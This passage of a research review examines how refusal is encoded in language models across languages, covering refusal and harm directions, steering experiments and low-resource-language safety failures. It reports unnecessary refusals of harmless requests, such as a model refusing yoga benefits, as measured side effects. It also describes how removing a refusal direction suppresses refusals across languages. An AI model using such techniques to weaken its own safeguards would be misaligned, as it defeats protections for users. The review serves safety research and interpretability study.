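Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran this test on 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted one average from the other. This gives a different candidate direction at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens that follow a user's request, so they tried the candidates and kept the one that best controlled refusals with little change to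 the model's other behaviour.

They then added the chosen direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused instructions they normally answered. For example, a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters declined to list three benefits of yoga for physical health on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Refusal may involve more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had a distinct direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to each other than to the rest. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. The proposed explanation is that all the kinds share a core of refusal features, while additional features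 shape the style of each. If the same is true of languages, a low cosine similarity between two languages' refusal directions does not prove that their refusal mechanisms are separate.

### Adding a direction in other languages

Wang and colleagues took directions from English, German and Thai and added each one while three models processed the harmful requests in PolyRefuse. All three directions reduced harmful answers across languages, in most cases to nearly zero. With the English direction, Gemma-2-9B complied with 0% of harmful requests in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell only from about 58% to 28%. Compliance in Yoruba also stayed higher than in other languages with the German and Thai directions. When a direction came from any language in which a model refuses reliably, removing it suppressed refusals in the other languages too.

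Wang and colleagues measured how parallel the directions are by comparing each language's direction with the harmful-minus-harmless difference in other languages at every layer. Similarity peaked near the layer that worked best for changing refusals, around layer 12 in Llama and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma.

But the way they built the directions favours this result. For each language, they discarded harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse. They judged this by the first token of the answer, using

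refusal score = log P(opening typical of a refusal) − log P(any other opening),

and dropped requests with a negative score. Typical openings included "Ich" in German and "Mo" in Yoruba, both of which mean "I". Each direction therefore describes requests that the model tended to refuse. That the directions are parallel suggests that a model refuses in much the same way in different languages when it does refuse. It is weaker evidence about the requests that get through, which in Yoruba are the majority.

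Wang and colleagues also tested those requests directly in six languages: German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese. Within each language, they averaged a model's internal representations of the harmful requests it had answered, and did the same for those it had refused. They then shifted the representations of the answered requests by the difference, towards the refused ones. Afterwards the models answered at most 25% of these requests, and in several cases none. So the refusal mechanism could act on requests that the models had originally answered. The experiment did not include Yoruba, however.

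The addition experiments measured only answers to harmful requests. As the yoga example shows, adding the direction strongly enough also makes a model refuse harmless requests, so a fall in compliance does not show that the model can tell the two apart. Aziz and colleagues tested selectivity by adding a direction pooled from ten high-resource languages only when a classifier labeled a request harmful, and removing it otherwise. They calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. In Swahili, Qwen's refusals of harmful requests rose from 22.9% to 56.6%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.0% to 10.4%. A direction from other languages can therefore support selective refusal in a low-resource one, though here a separate classifier determined when to add it.

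### Whether harmful and harmless requests separate less well

Wang and colleagues blame failed refusals on poor separation of harmful from harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares a request's average distance *a* from others in its own group with its average distance *b* from requests in the other group:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

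The score is averaged over all requests. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the best separation in all three models, as the explanation predicts. The other languages fit the explanation less well. In Llama, the two groups separate better in Yoruba than in German, although Llama complied with harmful requests far more often in Yoruba. Qwen shows the same mismatch. Yoruba has the lowest score only in Gemma.

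Wang and colleagues reply that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though the two groups are poorly separated. That is possible, since the silhouette score rises with compactness as well as distance. But if so, the score is a poor measure of separation, which their explanation depends on. The score also doesn't account for the threshold for refusal, so two groups could be far apart and both fall on the side where the model answers.

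### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova repeated the experiments in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to find out whether Yoruba's weaker results are typical of low-resource languages. She used Qwen2.5-14B, a larger version of the Qwen model in the table above. Dashes mark languages for which she reports no addition result.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
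|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The English direction nearly eliminated harmful answers in Belarusian and roughly halved them in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and that the English direction has limited effect in languages the model represents very differently from English.

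The threshold model described earlier gives another way to read the same numbers. In that model, a language model refuses when a request's score is above 0, and scores have a spread of 1. The refusal rates before and after addition then imply the following average scores.

| Language | Average score before | Average score after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Bashkir | −1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
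| Tajik | −1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The shift is almost the same in all three languages. On this reading, the English direction works about as well in Tajik as in Belarusian, but the Tajik requests start much further below the threshold, so many of them stay below it after the same push. Aziz and colleagues report something similar for Qwen2.5-7B, where requests in lower-resource languages needed a larger push before refusals peaked. These scores are inferred from refusal rates, not measured. The Gemma result also fits this explanation less well, because its drop from 58% to 28% in Yoruba implies a shift of only 0.8. Still, partial effects alone do not show that the mechanism is only partly shared.

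Removing the Tajik direction considerably weakened refusals in Belarusian and had some effect in English, so Ivanova's conclusion that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably changes refusals in any language is slightly too strong. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English.

These directions may be badly estimated because too few requests were averaged, as well as because of the small gap between averages described earlier. Wang and colleagues discarded the requests that the model was unlikely to refuse. Qwen refused only about 8% of harmful requests in Tajik, so few would have remained to average.

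The poor-separation explanation fits the silhouette scores of Qwen2.5-14B much better than those of Llama and the smaller Qwen. English, where Qwen2.5-14B refuses most, has the highest score, followed by Belarusian, Yoruba and then the two languages in which the model refuses almost nothing. But Ivanova measured separation at layer 30, which suits English. At that layer, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was most similar to it at layers 20 to 25. If a model represents harm at different depths in different languages, measuring at a single layer will make some languages look less well separated than they are. These peaks should not be given too much weight either, because a search over many layers and token positions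 will find some similarity by chance.

The study also tests only one model and relies on Google's translation software. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which are related to the three languages to different degrees, and was least confident in the Bashkir.

### Languages whose directions are not parallel

The strongest evidence against parallel directions comes from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues' *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). They translated questions from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of requests a model should decline, into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of each request to suit local culture. The table gives the cosine similarity at layer 16 between the English direction and the direction from the translated requests.

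| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Llama | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.14 |

Apart from Swahili in Llama, these directions are largely unrelated to the English one. Oppong and colleagues also calculate what share of the English difference remains in each language, which would be 50% in the two-number example above. The share was 27% for Swahili in Llama and below 10% in every other case. Results for the culturally adapted requests were similar, so cultural wording does not seem to be the main reason for the mismatch.

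Their figures imply that the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request in these languages was still 28% to 60% of the distance in English. The models therefore separated the two groups, but mostly along directions other than the English one. It is unclear what those directions represent. If the harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic or style, and those differences are not the same in English and Hausa, the directions will diverge for reasons unrelated to safety.

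Several differences in method could explain why Wang and colleagues found parallel directions and Oppong and colleagues did not. Wang and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model tended to refuse, chose the layer that worked best, and studied mostly languages with plenty of text. Oppong and colleagues compared languages at a fixed layer. The choice of layer can change the result, because Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that languages share the most in the middle layers, while safety signals are strongest in other layers.

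The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues. A cosine similarity of zero means that harmful and harmless requests have the same average score along the English direction. Yet they found that scores along their pooled direction mostly separate the two groups, including in Amharic and Swahili, with models from the same Llama and Qwen families. Someone would have to run both methods on the same requests to find out which difference between the studies matters.

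Even if Oppong and colleagues are right about the geometry, languages could still share the last part of the mechanism, which turns a signal into a refusal. Their experiment tests whether harmful requests in Hausa produce the English signal, but not whether the model would refuse if the signal were there, because they neither added the English direction nor looked at the models' answers. In a Bashkir experiment, adding the English direction halved harmful answers, even though the model's own direction for Bashkir was nearly at right angles to it. The last part of the mechanism may therefore work even in a language whose requests rarely trigger it.

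### When addition produces something other than refusal

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, added the English direction in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. His method raises a request's score to a minimum level α and leaves higher scores alone:

*h*′ = *h* + max(0, α − *h* · *v*) *v*.

With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, refusals of harmful requests rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in all four languages. One annotator read 128 outputs from the various models and judged 92% of the 70-billion-parameter model's apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% of those in Igala to be genuine. Faruna also reports that this model refused in the appropriate language, whereas an English refusal of a Yoruba request might only reproduce a response learned in English.

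The smaller models did worse. Most of their apparent refusals were replies that they did not understand the language, which don't help someone who asks a harmless question. Llama-3-8B came to refuse nearly all harmless requests. In Hausa, the strongest setting raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 51 percentage points, but the model then also refused 50% of harmless ones. The result in Igala was better, with a gain of 49 points and 6% of harmless requests refused.

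Faruna reports that the same treatment lowered refusals in Arabic, which he attributes to a mismatch between the Arabic and English directions. This is doubtful because Wang and colleagues found that adding the English direction reduced harmful answers across their languages, including Arabic, and one of their models was the same Qwen2.5-7B. Some of Faruna's figures are also inconsistent. One table shows Arabic refusals in Llama-3-8B rising by 21 points from 90%, which is impossible.

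His measure of distance from English compares the average activations for harmful requests without first subtracting those for harmless ones, so it mixes the effect of harm with the effect of language. By this measure Arabic is much further from English than Igbo is (0.90 against 0.41), but Llama-3-8B refused 90% of harmful requests in Arabic and 30% in Igbo.

### What a direction combines

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may represent both the harmfulness of a request and the model's refusal of it. In English the two nearly always occur together, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. The difference between the averages for the two sets therefore includes both, along with any difference in topic or phrasing. Keeping only the harmful requests that a model tends to refuse does not separate harmfulness from refusal, because the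 two sets still differ in both.

The yoga refusal illustrates the difficulty because it has two possible explanations. The added direction may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous and so refuse in the usual way. Or it may have made the model refuse first and then make up a reason. The direction is added at one layer, but its effects carry through all the later layers, so the final refusal is consistent with both explanations.

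Wang and colleagues accept part of this point. They describe their analysis as "downstream" of the step in which a model recognises harm, because they measure activations at the layer where changing the direction affects refusal most. But their poor-separation explanation is about recognition, and a model could recognise harm clearly at an earlier layer and lose that information before the layer they examined.

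Studies of single neurons avoid some of these problems because they don't need to assume that refusal lies along one line. *Who Transfers Safety?* intervenes on the neurons it identifies to check that they contribute to refusals. It then trains only the English safety neurons, using safety examples translated into other languages, so that the model uses these neurons more for requests in those languages. This made refusals more consistent across languages. The result suggests that English safety neurons can support refusals in other languages if requests in those languages activate them, but the training may have created some of the connection between those requests and the neurons.

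The evidence so far counts against the strict version of the two-representations account, in which refusing depends on English wording. A direction from English had a large effect on Tajik requests, and a direction from Thai had a large effect on English ones, whereas the strict version predicts little effect in either case. The evidence is still compatible with a weaker version, in which models can refuse in any language but have learned to do so mainly in response to English requests or requests they represent similarly. This version is hard to tell apart from the weak-link account, because both say that models have the means to refuse but that harmful requests in some languages fail to trigger them.

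## Whether models register harm that they fail to refuse

A harmful answer in Yoruba does not show whether the model failed to recognize the harm (the weak-recognition account) or recognized it and answered anyway (the weak-link account). Most of the directions described so far cannot distinguish these cases, because they mix the harmfulness of a request with the model's refusal of it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* introduced a way to measure harmfulness and refusal separately, which makes it possible to test the two accounts against each other.

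### Measuring harm apart from refusal

The researchers measured harm at the last token of the request itself, and refusal at the last of the fixed tokens that come before the answer. A request's harmfulness score in their work is

Δ = (1/*L*) Σ [cos(*h*, μ_harmful) − cos(*h*, μ_harmless)],

where the sum runs over the model's *L* layers, *h* is the request's activation at a layer, and the μ's are the average activations of harmful and harmless requests at that layer. A positive score means that the request resembles the harmful requests more than the harmless ones. The refusal score has the same form but compares the request with refused and accepted requests.

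In Llama 2 the two scores usually rose and fell together, but they diverged when the model made mistakes. Harmless requests that it refused tended to have negative harmfulness scores, so the model had not classed them as harmful. Superficial wording may have triggered these refusals. Llama 3, for example, declined to explain how to "strangle options", a technique in financial trading. Many of the harmful requests that Llama 2 accepted had positive harmfulness scores.

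To check that the scores measure different things, the researchers asked the model after each request whether the prompt could cause harm. It had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests switched Qwen2's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The direction behind the yoga refusal also came from the fixed tokens, so it may well have produced that refusal directly.

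The harmfulness score also roughly indicates how often models register harm in English requests that they fail to refuse. The score was positive for 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 accepted, 59.3% of those that Llama 3 accepted and 54.6% of those that Qwen2 accepted. So even in English, the language with the most training data, models sometimes fail to register harm and sometimes register it but comply anyway, in proportions that vary by model.

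The researchers also fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. If ordinary refusal training also mainly changes how a model responds rather than whether it recognises harm, it could produce a model that recognises harm in many languages but refuses reliably only in those its training examples covered. This is speculation, because the researchers trained models to comply and did not compare languages. They tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and describe their result as an existence proof.

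### Ranking requests in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues scored requests in 23 languages along their pooled high-resource direction, then measured how well the scores ranked harmful requests above harmless ones within each language. They used AUC (area under the curve), the same probability that distinguished the two invented models earlier. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

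If three harmful requests score 5, 4 and 2, and three harmless ones score 3, 1 and 0, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Subtracting 10 from all six scores leaves the AUC unchanged, but a model that refuses only when the score is above 2.5 would now refuse nothing. A high AUC with few refusals therefore means that the model has information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones but does not use it to refuse.

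The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and far above 0.5 even in the lowest-scoring low-resource languages. In the invented models, the AUC was 0.79 with weak recognition and 0.96 with a weak link. Most of the real AUCs are higher than weak recognition alone would predict.

The gap between a model's internal scores and its refusals is widest where refusals fail completely. Assuming a model refuses whenever its score passes a threshold, the same bell-curve formula can convert a pair of refusal rates into the AUC that would produce them. For Qwen2.5-7B, this AUC is 0.47 in Amharic and 0.53 in Yoruba, about the same as guessing. The model's internal scores rank requests far better, so much of the information in its activations doesn't affect whether it refuses.

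Scores for harmful requests were also lower in low-resource languages, in all three models. If scores for harmless requests fall by the same amount, a new threshold is enough to tell the two groups apart, but if the harmful scores fall further, some of the signal is lost. Both seem to happen. Aziz and colleagues found that thresholds set on high-resource languages often worked badly in other languages, especially in Qwen and Llama, and that one or two labelled examples of each kind from the new language often improved them. But they also report that the harmful scores shift down while the two groups remain separate, which suggests that the gap between the groups has narrowed.

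The same activations can give a high AUC and a low silhouette score, so high AUCs need not contradict the low silhouette scores that Wang and colleagues and Ivanova found outside English. For example, activations might consist of 1,000 numbers that each vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, with harmful and harmless requests differing in only one of the numbers, by 3 on average. The typical distance between two requests is then √2000 ≈ 44.7 if they are in the same group and √2009 ≈ 44.8 if they are in different groups, so the silhouette score is about 0.002. Yet ranking requests by that one number gives an AUC of 0.98. Because variation unrelated to harm can lower the silhouette score this much, a low score is weak evidence that a model fails to register harm.

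### Strengthening the signal

If a model registers that a request is harmful but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal, strengthening the signal should help. Aziz and colleagues' conditional steering does this whenever their classifier labels a request harmful, adding roughly the distance between harmless and harmful requests in high-resource languages. The table gives average selectivity in the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

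| Model | Before steering | Classifier trained on high-resource languages | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless local examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

Qwen and Gemma improved without any examples from the target language. Llama got worse until the researchers added such examples, so its signal is harder to use across languages. The examples alone do not explain the results, because a random direction calibrated with the same examples classified requests less well in every model.

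The published results also give a minimum for how often the models registered harm in requests they originally failed to refuse. Across the low-resource languages, the classifier labelled 84.5% of harmful requests as harmful in Qwen, but the unmodified model had refused only 28.8%. Even if the classifier caught every request that Qwen refused, it must also have caught at least 78% of those Qwen answered. The same calculation gives at least 68% for Gemma and 52% for Llama.

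These figures depend on the classifier being accurate. When it was calibrated in the same language, its F1 score averaged 0.91 for Gemma, 0.84 for Qwen and 0.80 for Llama. Labelling every request harmful would score 0.70 on this test set, so the estimate for Llama is the least reliable.

After steering, the models still answered many harmful requests. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled the request harmless in 93.7% of these cases. The same was true of only 32.2% in Qwen, which answered the other 67.8% even though the classifier had caught them and the direction was added. Llama's failures were split almost evenly between the two kinds. A better classifier threshold could fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but not most of Qwen's, where the problem seems to arise after the harm signal.

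Qwen's result may have a more mundane explanation. The steering may have been too weak, or the model may have produced garbled or irrelevant answers, which the automatic judge was told to count as non-refusals unless they clearly declined. In all three models, the requests that still went unrefused after steering were also closer to the classifier's threshold than those that steering corrected, so weak signals still played a part.

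On IndoSafety, a collection of harmful requests from Indonesia, the classifier missed only about 5% of requests, while the unmodified models refused between 6.0% and 16.2%. Steering raised refusals to 68.1% in Qwen, 88.7% in Gemma and 60.4% in Llama. Even with steering, Llama answered about half of the requests about regional sensitivities, although the classifier had caught them. But IndoSafety has no matching harmless requests, so Aziz and colleagues used everyday instructions from PolyRefuse. The classifier may therefore have learned to tell sensitive subjects from ordinary ones, which is easier than telling harmful requests from acceptable ones on the same subject.

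In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures, and that failing to act on the information is the larger problem in the models they studied. They add that some settings may still need better representations of harm. Their evidence supports this conclusion, but not the stronger claim in the title.

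### A model that registers harm early and refuses late

Kompella and Mahajan studied Sarvam-30B with a dataset that controls for subject matter by pairing each malicious request with a similar benign one. They translated 100 of these pairs into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

The network's activations depended least on language at layer 11. A classifier that guessed the language of a request from the activations was right 40% of the time at that layer, compared with 99.6% near the start of the network and 96% at the end. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. At layer 11, the English harm direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the directions from the Indian languages. Those directions were closer to each other, at 0.95.

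The harm signal was weaker in the Indian languages, though. The distance between the average harmful and benign requests was 22 to 25, about 60% to 67% of the 37.4 measured in English. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the refusal gap is not a failure to detect harm. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a weaker harm signal could contribute to the gap even if it points in the same direction as in English.

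They also computed a separate refusal direction by comparing refusals with answers that complied. It was almost at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of no more than 0.10 at any layer. The difference between refusing and complying was small early in the network and became much larger in the last layers. Harm and refusal could still be causally connected, because a later layer can respond to one direction by changing the activations along another.

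The researchers tested for such a connection by adding the harm direction to the model. Adding it at layer 10 in a single pass through the network made a refusal more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and had vanished by the output. When they added it again for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, and only 4% of benign ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made the model refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

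The 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 78%, which implies a sample of only about 40 requests. An automatic judge assigned the labels, and people did not check them on a large scale.

Repetition may matter because Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers. Even when the request was in an Indian language, 90% to 95% of the characters in this reasoning were from the basic Latin alphabet, and Kompella and Mahajan describe the model as deliberating in English. The added direction may therefore have acted on English reasoning about a Hindi request, which a model that answers immediately in Hindi would not produce.

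Another intervention supports the weak-link account more directly because it does not change the harm signal. The attention component in the last layer, which combines information from different tokens, made refusal less likely. With its output halved, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 1 of 35 benign ones, and it predicted ordinary text only slightly worse. So a model can have the harm signal and be able to refuse, but still answer because a later component suppresses the refusal.

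Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the study with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. This model also had late components that pushed for and against refusal. Strengthening the part that pushed for refusal raised the refusal rate by at most 24 points, to 59%, and stronger settings made the output incoherent. The version they used does not write out its reasoning, so they could not test whether refusals in other models also build up during text generation.

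### Why four African languages seem to give the opposite result

The high AUCs of Aziz and colleagues seem to contradict Oppong and colleagues, who found less than 10% of the English signal in almost every case.

A small remaining signal can still rank harmful requests above harmless ones if the scores vary little. Suppose that harmless English requests average 0 along the English direction and harmful ones average 10, and that the model refuses above 5. In Hausa the averages are 0 and 1, so 10% of the signal remains. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUC is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, although almost no request comes near the threshold. With a standard deviation of 1 the AUC falls to 0.76, and with 3 it falls to 0.59. Oppong and colleagues measured how far the average moved, which is not enough to calculate an AUC.

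This explanation works for small positive values, but several of theirs were negative. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests in Amharic and Swahili scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction, and a smaller spread can't turn that into a good ranking. Aziz and colleagues tested the same model in the same two languages at layer 15, while Oppong and colleagues used layer 16, so the model, languages and layer are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The layer may matter more for Llama, where the two studies used layers 10 and 16.

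The harmless requests are a more likely cause. Oppong and colleagues took the English ones from a safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and the Amharic, Hausa and Swahili ones from versions of Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions. The harmful requests were translations of the same English questions. The difference between harmful and harmless requests therefore includes a difference between their sources, which varies by language.

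Suppose harm moves the activations by (3, 0) in both English and Hausa. The difference between collections adds (0, 1) in English and (−2, −3) in Hausa, so the measured differences are (3, 1) and (1, −3). These are at right angles, since 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 0. A researcher would conclude that none of the English signal remained, even though harm had the same effect in both languages.

PolyRefuse has the opposite weakness. Its harmful and harmless requests also come from different collections, but the researchers translated both into every language. Any difference in subject or style between the collections therefore appears in all 23 languages and makes the directions look more alike than harm alone would. Aziz and colleagues probably overstate how well models register harm, and Oppong and colleagues probably understate it. The paired requests for Sarvam-30B avoid both problems, but they cover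 languages that the model's developers had targeted.

Oppong and colleagues' own results suggest that a single direction can miss information. They trained a classifier on English activations and applied it to the other languages. In Mistral, it gave Swahili requests a fairly high probability of being harmful, even though the Swahili and English directions pointed slightly away from each other. They interpret this as a response to broadly unsafe features rather than full agreement with the English direction.

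Their evidence about behaviour is limited because they calculated how likely each model was to begin with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani", and did not count refusals in generated answers. This probability averaged about 1% across languages and models, and 0.2% in Swahili. But Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili requests, so a list of stock phrases must miss most of the ways a model can decline.

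Native speakers also read samples of the output. In one sample, Mistral agreed to a Swahili request for help finding a buyer for stolen goods. Oppong and colleagues cite this as proof that the model clearly understood the language and the intent. But the annotation beside the example records that the model failed to understand one version of the request and had limited understanding of the other. The example therefore does not show that the model registered harm when it complied.

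### The two accounts, language by language

The table shows the harmful requests that the model still answered in the steering experiment of Aziz and colleagues. Each cell gives two figures, first for requests that the classifier missed and then for those it caught. Both are shares of all harmful requests, and they are approximate because they come from multiplying the published rates.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
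|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 13% / 31% | 2% / 1% | 28% / 18% |
| Amharic | 16% / 52% | 8% / 0% | 37% / 31% |
| Khmer | 16% / 10% | 9% / 0% | 22% / 20% |
| Sinhala | 8% / 17% | 9% / 0% | 14% / 21% |
| Yoruba | 5% / 8% | 10% / 0% | 17% / 50% |

The balance between missing harm and registering it without refusing varies as much between models as between languages. In Swahili, missed harm is the larger problem for Llama but the smaller one for Qwen. Either account can therefore be true only of a particular model in a language, not of the language in general.

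The best evidence for a weak link between registering harm and refusing comes from Qwen in Amharic. The classifier caught 83.6% of harmful requests, while the unmodified model had refused 4.4%. Even with the signal strengthened, the model answered more than half of them. However, Qwen's tokeniser breaks Amharic into small fragments, and the native speakers who worked with Oppong and colleagues found corrupted script and answers in Chinese, so some of Qwen's answers to harmful requests may be useless. In Llama, failing to register harm in Amharic is about as common as registering it without refusing.

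The Swahili evidence suggests that all three models have a usable signal. Gemma already refuses well, and Oppong and colleagues found a substantial share of the English signal, 27%, only in Llama. Qwen's failures fit the weak-link account better than Llama's do.

In Yoruba, the classifier caught most of the harmful requests that Llama still fails to refuse, which favours a weak link between registering harm and refusing. After steering, Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful requests but also 48.6% of harmless ones, so it can act on harm in Yoruba but declines for other reasons too. Neither a weak link nor a failure to register harm explains these unnecessary refusals.

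In Khmer and Sinhala, Qwen and Llama sometimes fail to recognize harmful requests and sometimes recognize them but don't refuse, while almost all of Gemma's few remaining failures are harmful requests it didn't recognize. In Burmese, the classifier for Llama stayed weak even after calibration with examples from most of the other low-resource languages, which is consistent with Llama recognizing harm poorly in Burmese.

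There is no good evidence on whether models register harm in Hausa and Twi requests, because the geometric comparison is confounded and Aziz and colleagues did not test these languages. However, a few answers to Twi prompts suggest poor understanding. For example, when asked in Twi for an offensive joke, Qwen replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof. A model that misidentifies the language has probably not understood the request or registered whether it is harmful.

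A weak link between registering harm and refusing better explains Sarvam-30B's failures to refuse in the five Indian languages, though a weaker harm signal probably contributes. This does not justify the same conclusion about Indian languages in other models, since few have had so much training in them.

Small models may not understand requests in Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole well enough to register harm that they then fail to refuse. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models harmful requests with a retrievable web page, and separately tested whether the models understood the requests. In four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, harmful answers became less common in these languages and Swahili, mainly because the models failed to understand the requests. Most of the non-harmful answers that the researchers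 audited in lower-resource languages were unusable rather than real refusals.

That finding also shows the limits of a high AUC. One of the four models was Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations separated harmful from harmless requests in the work of Aziz and colleagues. A few words about weapons or fraud may be enough to place a request on the harmful side, even if the model cannot work out what the user wants done. Nawal and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the four commercial models they tested. When the model retrieved the page, the share of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the lower-resource languages. Those models understood the requests well enough to give harmful answers, so a simple failure of comprehension cannot explain their behaviour, though they may not have recognised that the requests were harmful.

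Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B are still the most likely cases of weak harm recognition, but the evidence is a low silhouette score, which indicates that activations for harmful and harmless requests barely separate. Calculating an AUC from the same activations would show whether the model fails to register harm in these languages or registers it too weakly to refuse.

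## How helping and other trained traits are represented across languages

According to the two-representations account, a model also stores its disposition to help in a form that works in any language. Much of the support for this claim comes from research on how models represent meaning, because a model that represents a French request and its English translation the same way could presumably respond to both the same way.

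### Meaning in a shared form

One early study, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), used a technique called the logit lens. A model normally chooses its next token by comparing its last layer's activations with a stored vector for each token. The logit lens makes the same comparison at earlier layers, which gives the word the model would produce if it stopped there. According to *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the study found that activations in Llama 2's middle layers were closer to English words than to words in the language it was supposed to produce, at least on simple tasks such as translating a single word.

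Wu and colleagues found the same in ordinary text. When Llama 3 read Chinese passages from Wikipedia, its activations from layer 17 almost to the last layer were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. The intermediate language is not always English. Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, used Chinese as its intermediate language when it read English. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, had no clear intermediate language, but it represented English sentences and their Chinese translations similarly in its middle layers.

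They also showed that models use this shared form. They subtracted Llama 3's activations for "Bad" from those for "Good" and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This changed the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as using Spanish or Chinese words did.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Dumas, Wendler and colleagues in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). They prompted Llama 2 to translate the same word, such as "book", several times, each time between a different pair of languages, such as German to Italian. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of the word to be translated and averaged them across the prompts. Then they prompted the model to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese and replaced its activations at the last token of the French word with the averages for "book".

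The model answered with the Chinese word for "book", although none of the original prompts had asked for a translation into Chinese. To see why the averaging matters, suppose that activations are the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language:

*z*(book, German) = *z*(book) + *z*(German).

Averaging activations over five languages made the correct Chinese word more likely than activations from a single prompt did. Dumas and colleagues saw the same improvement in several other models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3. Averaging leaves the concept part intact and blends only the language parts. If the model had a separate German "book" and Russian "book", averaging would mix the two concepts, and the model could not translate the result.

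They tested only simple concepts, mostly things one could draw, in languages with a fair amount of text, such as Finnish, Korean and Russian. They included none of the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested.

### Why shared meaning is not a shared disposition

A model can represent the meaning of a request in a language-neutral form and still not respond usefully. Before tuning, Llama 2 went off topic in most of its replies in Shen and colleagues' test, even though the same model could translate "book" from a representation averaged over several languages. Tuning has to add a tendency to act on requests, and that tendency could apply to all languages or mainly to English.

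Representations of meaning that are shared across languages could explain how a tendency learned in English spreads to other languages. This explanation applies equally to helping and refusing, because the harmfulness of a request is also part of its meaning. Dumas and colleagues suggest that language-neutral concepts would explain why both instruction tuning and safety tuning in English carry over to other languages. The research on meaning therefore gives no reason to expect helping to transfer better than refusing.

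Testing the account requires evidence about the disposition itself. Researchers have come closest by measuring the character that a tuned model adopts by default.

### The assistant axis

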